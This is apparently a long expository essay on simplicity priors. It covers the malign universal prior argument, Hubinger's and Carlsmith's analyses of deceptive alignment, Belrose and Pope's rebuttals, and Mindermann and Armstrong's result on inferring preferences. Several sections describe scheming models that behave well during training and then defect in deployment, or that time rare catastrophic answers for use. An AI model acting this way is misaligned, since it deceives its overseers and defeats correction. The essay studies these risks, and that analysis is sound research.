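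Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, raised a more serious problem. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 human answers and then answers 10,000 more questions from the same pool. If it gives a catastrophic answer at random one time in 10,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. A network with aims of its own could follow such a policy without being able to tell training from use. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. But he argued that without something like Z, people could not even recognise a bad answer to a question they did not understand, so they could not begin to remedy rare failures.

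*Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the single pool is a simplification, because a real network could learn to keep track of time or notice when nobody can modify it any longer. Another reader asked how anyone could learn a trustworthy prior using networks whose own prior might already be untrustworthy.

Searching for Z may also be much harder than training a network directly, because text has no gradient to follow. Christiano counts this among the problems that could make the approach uncompetitive. Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". She later said on a podcast, in a remark quoted in the *Notes*, that nobody had a version in mind that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right to her.

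## The view that hypotheses inside the prior can defeat its designer

Christiano wants people to supply the prior partly because he distrusts the universal prior. In a 2016 blog post, he argued that it may be "malign". Some of its short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. If the inhabitants of such a universe predict our data well, their program gains weight, and they may then choose their next predictions to suit their own aims. If Christiano is right, a designer can choose a description language carefully and still end up with a learner that serves somebody else's aims. The LessWrong forum's index of the debate, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

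### Direct and indirect hypotheses

A hypothesis can predict data directly, by describing the world that produces them, or indirectly, by describing an agent or reasoner that predicts them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show why an indirect hypothesis can be shorter. Python^10 works like Python, except that it ignores any letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. A program of 1,000 letters therefore becomes 10,000 letters long. But Python has a command, exec, that runs text in quotation marks. Typing its four letters ten times each takes 40 characters, and the original program can follow in quotation marks at its normal length. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

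Unlike an interpreter such as exec, a reasoner might have aims. Christiano thinks drawing a program at random is a poor way to form expectations, even in a sensible language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could do better just by thinking. For example, it could consider only hypotheses that explain why it exists and in which its actions matter, which excludes the great majority of programs.

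Suppose a direct description of our world takes 1,000 bits. If describing an agent takes 300 bits, and the agent's better prior gives the same world a probability of 2^−600, the indirect description takes 900 bits, 100 fewer than the direct one. Christiano argues that the designer has chosen a prior that agents inside it can improve on, so those agents outcompete it and take over its predictions. He adds that there is no sharp line between direct and indirect hypotheses.

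Xu argues that an indirect hypothesis can predict accurately and then turn harmful without needing extra bits for an instruction to switch. In the emerald example, B took seven more bits than A because it had to name a second colour and a day. The program of an indirect hypothesis instead specifies a universe, and the inhabitants work out for themselves when a false prediction would be useful.

For an agent that acts on its predictions, the result could resemble Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) describes an agent whose world model suddenly predicts that most available actions would be disastrous. The agent can't just ignore the threat, because it needs beliefs about the consequences of its actions to choose one.

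### How the inhabitants could reach the learner

Every program needs a rule for which part of its computation to output. Xu's example is a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The output might be the state of one cell, read at regular intervals. Inhabitants who controlled that cell would control the program's predictions.

In the discussion under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano describes the scenario from the point of view of a civilisation that discovers a Turing machine with only 22 states could produce its physics. It takes this as a clue that it may exist inside somebody's universal prior. It studies simulations of other civilisations to learn which of them use such priors, on which machines and for which decisions. The program that produces its universe might generate output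 in many ways, most of them beyond the civilisation's control. The civilisation uses the channels it can easily influence to write out the data those learners have seen, followed by predictions that serve its own aims. It never finds out whether this works. The project need not be a priority, because even if the civilisation has only a 1 per cent chance of attempting it, the hypothesis's prior weight falls by only about 7 bits.

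A critic in the same discussion objects that the inhabitants cannot discover the output rule, because it has no effect on anything in their world. If the machine has 80 instructions, and each can output 0, 1 or nothing, there are 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. An agent this unsure which action would work has little reason to act.

Christiano answers that a direct hypothesis faces the same difficulty, because only a very odd rule would output the readings of one particular camera on Earth. The inhabitants can ignore rules that produce nothing coherent and try to influence many of the others at once, for instance by building enormous structures or creating the highest-energy events in their universe. This is a good answer to the claim that their ignorance makes the attempt pointless. He also claims that the inhabitants would control far more of the likely output rules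 than the camera accounts for, but this is a judgement, since nobody has calculated the distribution of those rules.

### The comparison in bits

Wei Dai's comparison, which Wyeth quotes, concerns two places. Predictoria is a planet where a learner uses the universal prior. Adversaria is home to a civilisation that simulates Predictoria and interferes with the simulations at crucial moments. Dai assumes that both have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions. The shortest descriptions then have these lengths:

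real Predictoria = K(P) + K(its starting conditions given P) + K(pointer to the planet)

simulated Predictoria = K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions given P) + K(pointer to the simulation).

The laws cancel. Adversaria's technology and motives don't need separate terms, because they develop from its starting conditions. Only the starting conditions and pointers can make a difference. Some invented numbers show how much depends on them:

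| | Real planet | Simulations easy to locate | Simulations hard to locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 bits | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 110 bits | 110 bits |
| Finding the planet or the simulations | 80 bits | 50 bits | 80 bits |
| Picking one simulation out of 2^40 | none | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Total for one copy | 680 bits | 700 bits | 730 bits |
| Odds, all simulations to the real planet | | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 1 to 1,000 |

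In the last row, the weights of about a trillion simulations add up, which cancels the 40 bits needed to pick one out. Running more simulations therefore does not necessarily help Adversaria, because each one then takes more bits to pick out. The odds depend on the starting conditions and on how easy the simulations are to locate compared with the real planet, and nobody knows either.

Dai also assumes that civilisations like Predictoria's fairly often go on to run such simulations. If few do, the combined weight of the Adversarias falls.

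When the two universes have different laws, Wyeth reduces the problem to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to the learner. Most places in a universe, such as the inside of a star or a dust cloud, contain no learner, so a direct hypothesis needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Adversaria simulates only places where someone makes decisions, so its hypothesis can leave out most of those bits.

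This advantage is limited, however, because a direct hypothesis could use Adversaria's laws to generate an example of intelligence and then look for something similar in Predictoria. The pointer to the learner therefore can't be much longer than the description of Adversaria's laws, and Wyeth concludes that Adversaria does not start with a drastic advantage.

Xu estimates that a universe with agents might be described in about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The rules of the Game of Life take as little as 6 bytes in some languages, and he allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an output rule. By comparison, he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is using a universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision.

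The starting pattern is a guess. An indirect hypothesis must also reproduce the same facts, so the contrast with a million bytes is less decisive. Such a hypothesis saves bits only if the inhabitants concentrate on learners in this situation. Xu suggests that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would save 30 to 40 bits.

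Charlie Steiner started from the opposite intuition in a 2022 LessWrong post. He thought that on any universal machine there would be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. After roughly estimating the complexities, he was surprised to conclude that the prior is malign, though he still thought it was not a big deal.

### A prior that leaves out the learner

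Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gave serious weight to a simulation, people should too, and that it was wrong to call this an attack. He changed his mind after Sam Eisenstat, a researcher in agent foundations, explained the argument differently. In Eisenstat's explanation, the programs in the prior only output sequences, and their weights do not reflect the fact that any learner using the prior would have to run on a computer inside the world it predicts.

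People know that whoever makes inferences about our universe is part of it, so they do not expect their observations to come from inside a star. If only one in 2^70 of a universe's data streams reaches a learner, a person who considers only those streams saves 70 bits on the pointer. The universal prior does not include this correction, often called the anthropic update, but the inhabitants of Adversaria apply it when they choose whom to simulate.

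Wyeth compares the mistake to an argument for the existence of God. Someone who finds it surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock might infer that a thinking creator wanted them to exist. Much of the surprise disappears for someone who already assumes that only thinking beings ask such questions.

A designer might therefore try to correct the prior. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a "naturalized" form of Solomonoff induction, which would perform the anthropic update itself. But alien civilisations could build naturalised learners too and feed them plausible copies of our learner's data, so our learner could infer that it runs on a computer without being able to infer whose.

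Wyeth still sees many obstacles for Adversaria:

- It has to be simple and have enough computing power for the simulations.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there, because a program that contained a ready-made description of intelligence could use it to find the learner in Predictoria directly.
- Life probably has to evolve early, since pointing to a very late time may take too many bits.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
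- They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators.

In reply to the last point, Xu argues that if 100 civilisations with equal influence want different things, each can act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that their efforts rarely cancel out.

Adversaria's influence should also shrink over time. A hypothesis about interference has to specify when the interference happens, so only moments with short descriptions get much weight. Fewer than 2^20 moments, about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, however long history lasts. Such moments become rarer as history goes on, and a learner that sees no interference eventually concludes that it is not in this kind of simulation. Dai points out that the simulators could abandon each altered simulation and start again from an untouched copy, so the threat would persist as the learner gathers data. Wyeth accepts that the fear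 could influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important decisions, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn’t malign 'in practice'".

### Doubts about the premises

In 2024, a blogger called nostalgebraist raised a problem for this view that does not depend on counting bits. The inhabitants of a program live in a computable world, so they cannot compute the universal prior or exactly simulate a learner that uses it. They can affect the prior, but they can't work out which effects they would want. They could simulate a learner that uses a computable substitute, but any practical substitute would favour fast programs. Their program is slow because it simulates a whole universe, including galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, so they would have little influence over that learner.

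Simulation also leads to a regress. A learner that runs the inhabitants' program also runs their simulation of the learner, which runs their program again, and each level runs more slowly than the last. The inhabitants produce their output long before they see the learner read it.

One of nostalgebraist's readers replied that the inhabitants could use approximate reasoning, just as an expert advising a government can guess how officials will weigh ten competing opinions without building a copy of the government. In response, nostalgebraist argued that approximation might change the problem completely, because errors could grow from one level to the next. The reader answered that rough models of the deeper levels are often good enough, giving the example of a chess program that can play well even if it treats moves deep in its search as random. The exchange ended without a formal model that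 could settle the question.

Matolcsi (2024) thinks the universal prior is not essential to the danger, as he explains in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that always gives its honest best prediction. People ask it which choice their president is more likely to approve of ten years later, going to war with aliens or giving in to their demands. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the Oracle calculates that it is probably in one of many simulations of this moment. It also expects the simulators to have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans', and to reward concessions. It therefore predicts that the president is more likely to approve of giving in.

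Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for every real crisis, but the real decision affects a billion times as many resources as each simulated one. The real case then matters a million times as much as all the simulations together, so people should act as if they were in it. This remedy changes how they use a prediction without changing the prior. It would not protect AIXI, because AIXI's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 both in a simulation and in reality. AIXI would need a goal that gives more weight to a real universe than to a simulated one.

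Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the intermediate term. But his version answers part of nostalgebraist's objection, because the Oracle is a computable system that reasons about simulators in general terms.

### Changing the machine

Suppose the best indirect hypothesis leads the best direct one by 20 bits. Switching to another universal machine can change that lead by at most the combined length of the compilers between the two machines. If each compiler is 5 bits long, the indirect hypothesis stays at least 10 bits ahead. Longer compilers allow a bigger change, but it could favour either hypothesis. The switch puts the direct hypothesis ahead only if it adds more than 20 bits to the indirect hypothesis relative to the direct one.

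A designer who had the correct world model could give it a short codeword, as U_bad does for one chosen string. A designer without it has to penalise indirect hypotheses as a class, but no feature of a program's code reliably shows that it will produce a reasoner. The inhabitants might also take the choice of machine into account. Xu expects them to look for learners whose machines give the inhabitants' universe a short description.

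Christiano prefers to remove the advantage by giving the learner a prior as good as any that an agent inside it could use. A hypothesis would then save nothing by making its predictions through an agent. He proposes learning such a prior from people. BoMAI's memory penalty has a different purpose, and it would not count the memory that a model used to simulate another universe between episodes.

### Penalties on running time

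The weight a program gets under the universal prior does not depend on how long it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises a program by roughly its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the penalty, and making a program a trillion times slower adds about 40.

This looks promising against Adversaria, because its program has to simulate another universe before it can simulate Predictoria. In the table's middle column, the simulations start 20 bits ahead. If they take a trillion times longer to run than a direct simulation of Predictoria, they end up 20 bits behind.

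But the penalty also applies to direct hypotheses, and simulating our universe in full would take enormous computation. Suppose the full simulation takes 2^300 steps, while a reasoner that relies on approximations needs only 2^50. The speed prior then penalises the direct hypothesis by 300 bits and the reasoner by 50, which gives the reasoner a 250-bit advantage.

A strict time limit could exclude the true world model. One commenter on Wyeth's post still defends such limits. His predictor considers every program up to a certain length and runs each for at most T steps. Its total loss has the usual kind of bound relative to any program within those limits. He points out that most working science also relies on approximations that need little computation, rather than simulating the world particle by particle.

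A critic replies that the predictor may find an efficient reasoner with its own prior and aims. If the world is moderately complex, many such reasoners could have shorter descriptions than the world does. The loss bound does not exclude them, because they would predict accurately almost always and could choose when to mislead the learner.

The penalty is therefore more useful against programs that evolve a whole universe than against programs that contain a compact reasoner from the start. Wyeth's argument that ready-made intelligence would make the direct route shorter offers little protection against the second kind, because that route still requires simulating Predictoria, which incurs too large a penalty.

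### The smallest circuit

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which performs one simple operation once, so its size reflects the amount of computation as well as the number of instructions. A short loop that runs a million times would need about a million copies of its gates. Preferring small circuits is therefore a stronger remedy than the speed prior, which adds a penalty of only one bit for each doubling of running time. The title of Evan Hubinger's post in the LessWrong index, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), raises the worry that even the smallest circuit for a task might contain a reasoner that performs well only while this serves its own aims.

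There is a simple argument that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not pursue aims of its own. Suppose a circuit uses 900 gates to work out the correct answer and another 100 to decide whether giving that answer serves its aims. Removing the 100 gates leaves a smaller circuit that always gives the correct answer, so the original was not the smallest.

This argument assumes that a reasoner's aims are separate from the part that computes its answers. But the aims may determine which calculations are worth making, so removing the aims could ruin the answers. A single planner that handles many different problems might also need fewer gates than a collection of specialised circuits without aims. The argument therefore does not prove that the smallest circuit is safe.

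Even a proof would be hard to use. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of gates, so an engineer could not check them all to find the smallest one for a large task. The engineer would have to use whatever circuit a practical search found, and that search would have its own inductive bias.

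## Whether simplicity can single out a goal

A designer who wants a learner to adopt somebody's goal could have it watch that person and look for the simplest goal that explains their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. An observer can make any goal fit the behaviour by changing the assumptions about how well the person pursues it.

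### Five explanations of one dealer

Their model describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a dealer sees one stone at a time, either in a quiet shop or in a crowded market. He buys green stones in both places but blue stones only in the market. Most people would conclude that he wants only green stones and gets carried away in a crowd. The table compares this sensible explanation with four others. Each cell gives the reward for buying the stone, then the reward for leaving it.

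| Planner | Green, shop | Green, market | Blue, shop | Blue, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: takes the higher reward in the shop, always buys in the market | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy: takes the higher reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lower reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
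| Reversed: flips the sign of every reward, then acts like the sensible planner | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| What the dealer does | buys | buys | leaves it | buys |

All five pairs produce the same four actions. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, so the dealer's only aim is to behave as he does. The anti-greedy planner seeks the lowest reward, so it follows π when the greedy planner's rewards are negated. Mindermann and Armstrong call these three pairs degenerate. The reversed pair negates both halves of the sensible explanation, and the two negations cancel.

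An assistant trying to help the dealer would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. If it accepted the sensible explanation, it would stop him from buying blue stones in the market. If it accepted the greedy one, it would leave him alone, because it would consider everything he does already ideal. The anti-greedy explanation would lead it to try to prevent every action he takes, and the reversed one would lead it to steer him away from green stones.

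Watching the person for longer would not single out his goal. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned.

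### Why the degenerate pairs are short

A simplicity prior usually rescues a learner from this kind of ambiguity, but here it does not. Any pair that explains π also provides a program for π, which is to run the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair, in turn, consists of a program for π plus a few instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 if the action matches this, otherwise 0". In symbols,

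K(any pair that explains π) ≥ K(π) − a

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b,

where a and b are the lengths of those short instructions. A degenerate pair is therefore at most a + b bits longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Suppose that the dealer's policy takes 40 bits and that a and b are 5 bits each. Every explanation then takes at least 35 bits, and the degenerate ones take at most 45.

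A ten-bit difference in length still changes the prior odds by a factor of about a thousand, so the proof allows a simplicity prior to favour the sensible explanation for being slightly shorter. But the size of that difference depends on how briefly the language expresses "ignore" or "match". The reversed pair differs from the sensible one only by two negations, so their lengths must also be close, and we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what the dealer wants from its exact opposite.

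Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proof, that a sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and which behaviour counts as a mistake, and the policy alone does not contain this information. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and individuals, and people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

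This is plausible for people but need not hold for every agent. The shortest description of a chess program's behaviour may well be "search for moves that lead to checkmate", which contains a sensible planner and a sensible goal. Even so, that pair and the indifferent planner are about equally simple, because the indifferent planner can use the same description as its program for π.

The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* consider other measures of simplicity. A penalty on running time need not count against the greedy pair. A basic greedy planner has to run π once for every possible action to find the one that earns 1, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise that the function only wraps π, and run π once. Limiting only the planner's length still allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's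 length still allows the indifferent one. If the planner and reward function must have similar lengths, an observer can satisfy that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

### What has to be added

A change of description language can reverse the result. Mindermann and Armstrong mention a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the sensible pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. Like Müller's machine with a codeword for one string, this language is useful only to a designer who already knows the answer. It also has to give "the opposite of" a very long encoding, or the reversed pair would be short too. Their theorem excludes such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, including this double negation, add only a small number of bits.

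A designer who doesn't already know the answer could use a language that gives short codes to certain planners, such as those that usually choose well but make occasional random errors. This would help only because it builds in a belief about how people pursue what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption. It restricts the planner, the reward function or both, and it can't be learned from observing behaviour. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who has made a mistake. One method the paper cites starts with a planner that makes random errors and then adapts it to a person's systematic ones.

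Another approach is to look inside the agent. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* give an example in which Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to win his affection by losing to him, having judged from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. Her action is the same in both cases, but her algorithm may differ. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob's affection. This reading also needs an assumption that the behaviour does not provide, namely that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for that chance.

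### Simple goals in trained systems

The dealer's five explanations agree about everything he will ever do, but two goals that a trained network might have may produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later. Simplicity could therefore matter in practice if the training procedure tends to find networks with simple goals.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that selecting for simplicity would tend to find the wrong goals. He treats a network as a world model, a procedure for making plans and an objective. He assumes that training is so varied and demanding that any network that does well must understand exactly what its designers want. Three kinds of network could meet that standard, and he illustrates them with people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ has God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies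 it. Blaise Pascal wants something else but obeys to avoid hell. A network like Pascal is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different, long-term goal afterwards.

All three networks need much the same world model and planning procedure, so Hubinger compares only their objectives. The first has to contain the designers' whole goal. The second needs a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what they want, and the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every case. The third, deceptive network needs only some long-term goal, and the simplest will do. Suppose these objectives take 300, 40 and 15 bits. A prior that halves with each extra bit then favours the third network over the second by about 33 million to 1. If the designers' goal becomes more complicated, the first objective gets longer and the second may too,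 but the third stays the same length.

The deceptive network chooses the same actions in training as the other networks, so good behaviour there is no evidence against it and does not reduce the advantage it gets from the simplicity prior.

Hubinger sees one bias that favours the other networks, a preference for fast networks, because deciding whether to play along takes extra computation, as in the argument about the smallest circuit. But he doubts that designers can rely on this preference. In experiments on translation, the smallest networks that fitted the training data perfectly did worst on new data. He also limits his argument about simplicity to training that reliably converges on the simplest solution, and gives a separate argument for training in which the outcome depends on the order in which a network learns things. He describes designers as "some number of bits underwater" but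 does not know how many. Ten bits might be easy to overcome, but 10,000 might require a different way of training.

### How many bits separate two goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines what "simple" means in this argument. It could mean that the network's algorithm would be a short program if written in a language such as Python. That measure depends on the language, and Carlsmith does not see why the compiler constant, which limits how much a change of language can alter a program's length, should be harmless here. Many compilers are longer than 25 bits, so changing the language could reverse a 25-bit gap between two goals.

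Alternatively, an algorithm's simplicity could be measured by how few of its own parameters the network uses to run it. Carlsmith prefers this measure because it avoids the choice of a programming language and suggests why training might favour simplicity. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to improve performance. He warns against using "simpler" to mean just "more probable to begin with", since the claim that training favours simple goals would then be true but empty.

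He then estimates how much capacity a simple goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A goal that needed only one parameter would save at most about a millionth of the network's capacity.

Even this is too generous, because a deceptive network must also understand honesty to imitate it. Once the concept is in the world model, making it a goal takes only the extra parameters needed to point to it. If the network has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit pointer can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total. It also isn't obvious that pointing to a complicated concept takes more bits than pointing to a simple one.

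Fifty parameters is a tiny share of the network, but in a prior that halves with every bit, a 50-bit difference means odds of about 10^15 to 1. Hubinger's figures are in bits of probability and Carlsmith's are in shares of capacity, and converting between them depends on how strongly training favours each parameter saved. Carlsmith does not assume that the probability of a network is proportional to its simplicity. If saving 50 parameters in a trillion barely affects performance, the simplest goal may have almost no advantage.

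The saving could also disappear if a deceptive network needs extra parameters for its strategy. Hubinger holds that such a network works out its strategy as it runs and does not have to store it. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning about when to play along and when to defect may need parameters of its own, and more than 50 of them would outweigh the saving from the simpler goal.

Carlsmith also draws out an odd prediction. If training strongly favours simple goals, and the path it takes does not matter, then a network trained to collect gold coins might end up with whatever goal is simplest, such as maximising the amount of hydrogen, even though hydrogen never came up in training. He finds this hard to believe. One could reply that concepts prominent in training become easier to use as goals, but that would also favour the intended goal, which is among the most prominent.

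There is also reason to expect simplicity to shape a network's goals less than its world model. If networks prefer simple patterns because the patterns in real data tend to be simple, the preference improves their predictions. Carlsmith points out that this explanation does not apply to goals because, on most views of morality, there is no true goal for a simple one to approximate. A network's preference for simplicity might still carry over to its goals, but its success at prediction does not show that it does.

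### Objections to counting goals

Hubinger introduces his comparison by counting one way to be Christ, a few ways to be Luther, and a great many ways to be Pascal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. It succeeded even though there are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the functions that fit all the examples but fail elsewhere outnumber the useful ones by a factor too large for standard software to compute.

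Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so is not the reason either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data perfectly but do no better than chance on other data. These networks had parameters close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5 per cent on new data, yet ordinary training does not find them. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, because its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half.

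Hubinger answers by counting programs instead of functions, an approach others develop in the discussion under the post. In a program of 20,000 bits, storing the 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, which leaves 5,800 that can take any value. If a rule for addition takes 500 bits, it leaves 19,500. Programs that add then outnumber programs that memorise by about 2^13,700 to 1, so the corrected count predicts that the network will generalise. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the same post, concludes that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. A program that has to specify "helpfulness" uses bits that could take any value in a program with an arbitrary goal.

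This answers the parody, but it turns the count into a claim about program length. Belrose says she would be shocked if the simplicity that networks favour had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger admits that researchers understand these preferences poorly. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) still makes the argument conditional on there being no good reason to expect training to select the rarer outcome, which is what the two sides disagree about.

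Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, this time of the argument from simplicity. A network that memorises its examples could give the same answer to everything else, which looks simpler than answering correctly. But it would still have to store the answers to all 992 examples. A deceptive network does not have to store anything comparable, because it can use its world model to work out what its trainers want. Byrnes notes that only a system capable of such planning can do this, so the success of simple networks at learning simple tasks is little evidence either way about deceptive networks.

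Their deeper objection is that a network may have no separate objective whose length anyone could measure. They think a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, rather than plot against the hospital to avoid lawsuits. The classifier's score is therefore a poor guide to what the whole system is trying to do. Belrose adds that they did not mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

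If they are right, Hubinger's sum of three lengths has no third term, so a simplicity prior over goals has nothing to act on. But Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is also a problem for them. If a goal is whatever summarises behaviour most compactly, the dealer has several goals at once, including one goal and its opposite. All the summaries predict the same actions, so the conflict doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict him, but it does matter to someone who has to decide whether he would welcome help.

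### What a designer would have to know

To make an intended goal simpler than its rivals, a designer would need to know how the network represents it and how many parameters it takes to turn that representation into a goal. The designer would need to know the same things about the simplest rival that behaves equally well in training, including how many parameters it uses for any reasoning about when to behave as intended. The designer would also need to know how much more likely training is to produce a goal for each parameter saved. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a 50-parameter advantage would be decisive or irrelevant.

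An experiment could estimate how strongly training favours simpler goals. Researchers would train many copies of a network on a task that several goals fit equally well, measure how many parameters each goal requires, and then put the copies in situations where the goals lead to different actions. If each extra parameter halved the number of copies with a given goal, even small differences in simplicity would justify Hubinger's fears. Carlsmith's doubts would be justified if more copies learned the goals that were prominent in training, despite those goals needing more parameters. If a network trained on gold coins instead pursued hydrogen, a simpler element, that would be striking evidence of a strong preference for simplicity.

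The disagreement with Belrose and Pope needs a different test. Researchers could find a part of a network that seems to hold its goal, replace the contents and see how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations. If all its behaviour shifted to serve the new goal, goals would be separate enough to have a description length. Goals would not be that separate if only a few habits changed.

The same intervention could distinguish the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners, which observing the dealer cannot do. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer sees the planner applied to only one reward function. If an engineer could replace it with another, such as one that rewarded buying only blue stones, the indifferent planner would carry on as before, the greedy one would buy only blue stones and the anti-greedy one would buy only green. The engineer would still have to know what the new contents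 represented in the network, as with the variables in Alice's algorithm.

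## What fixes a trained network's preference for simple functions

Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about how likely a network is to acquire a simple goal, partly because nobody knows how strongly training favours simple goals. Researchers have measured how strongly it favours simple functions, which are easier to observe than goals. A function here means a network's output for every possible input. The measurements also show which design choices strengthen or weaken this preference.

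### From weights to functions

In the comparison with a universal prior, a network's architecture plays the part of the machine and its weights play the part of the program. The weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map. It assigns to each setting of the weights, θ, the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives a distribution over functions:

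P(f) = the probability that f_θ = f for a random θ.

This is the network's prior before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it obeys a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling on a function's probability. The derivation requires the map itself to have a short description and many weight settings to share a function. It does not prove that a network prefers anything, since a map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy the bound. Whether real networks have the bias is a matter for experiment.

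The early experiments used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output. The inputs and output were each 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a row of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which works like file compression and gives a low score to a row made of repeated blocks.

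Every function that appeared often had low complexity. The frequencies fitted the rule that the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r). This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. The researchers estimated that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples can show only about ten of these directly. They extrapolated the rest by extending the rule to the rarest function. Drawing the random weights from a different distribution hardly changed how probability fell with rank.

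These experiments established that an untrained network can have a strong preference for simple functions. They could not show that this preference makes trained networks generalise well, because nobody had a way to change it and see how generalisation was affected.

### No compiler between architectures

The invariance theorem for universal machines does not apply to a network with a fixed number of layers and units. The theorem relies on a compiler that lets one machine imitate another, but such a network cannot run every program, so no compiler lets it imitate every other architecture.

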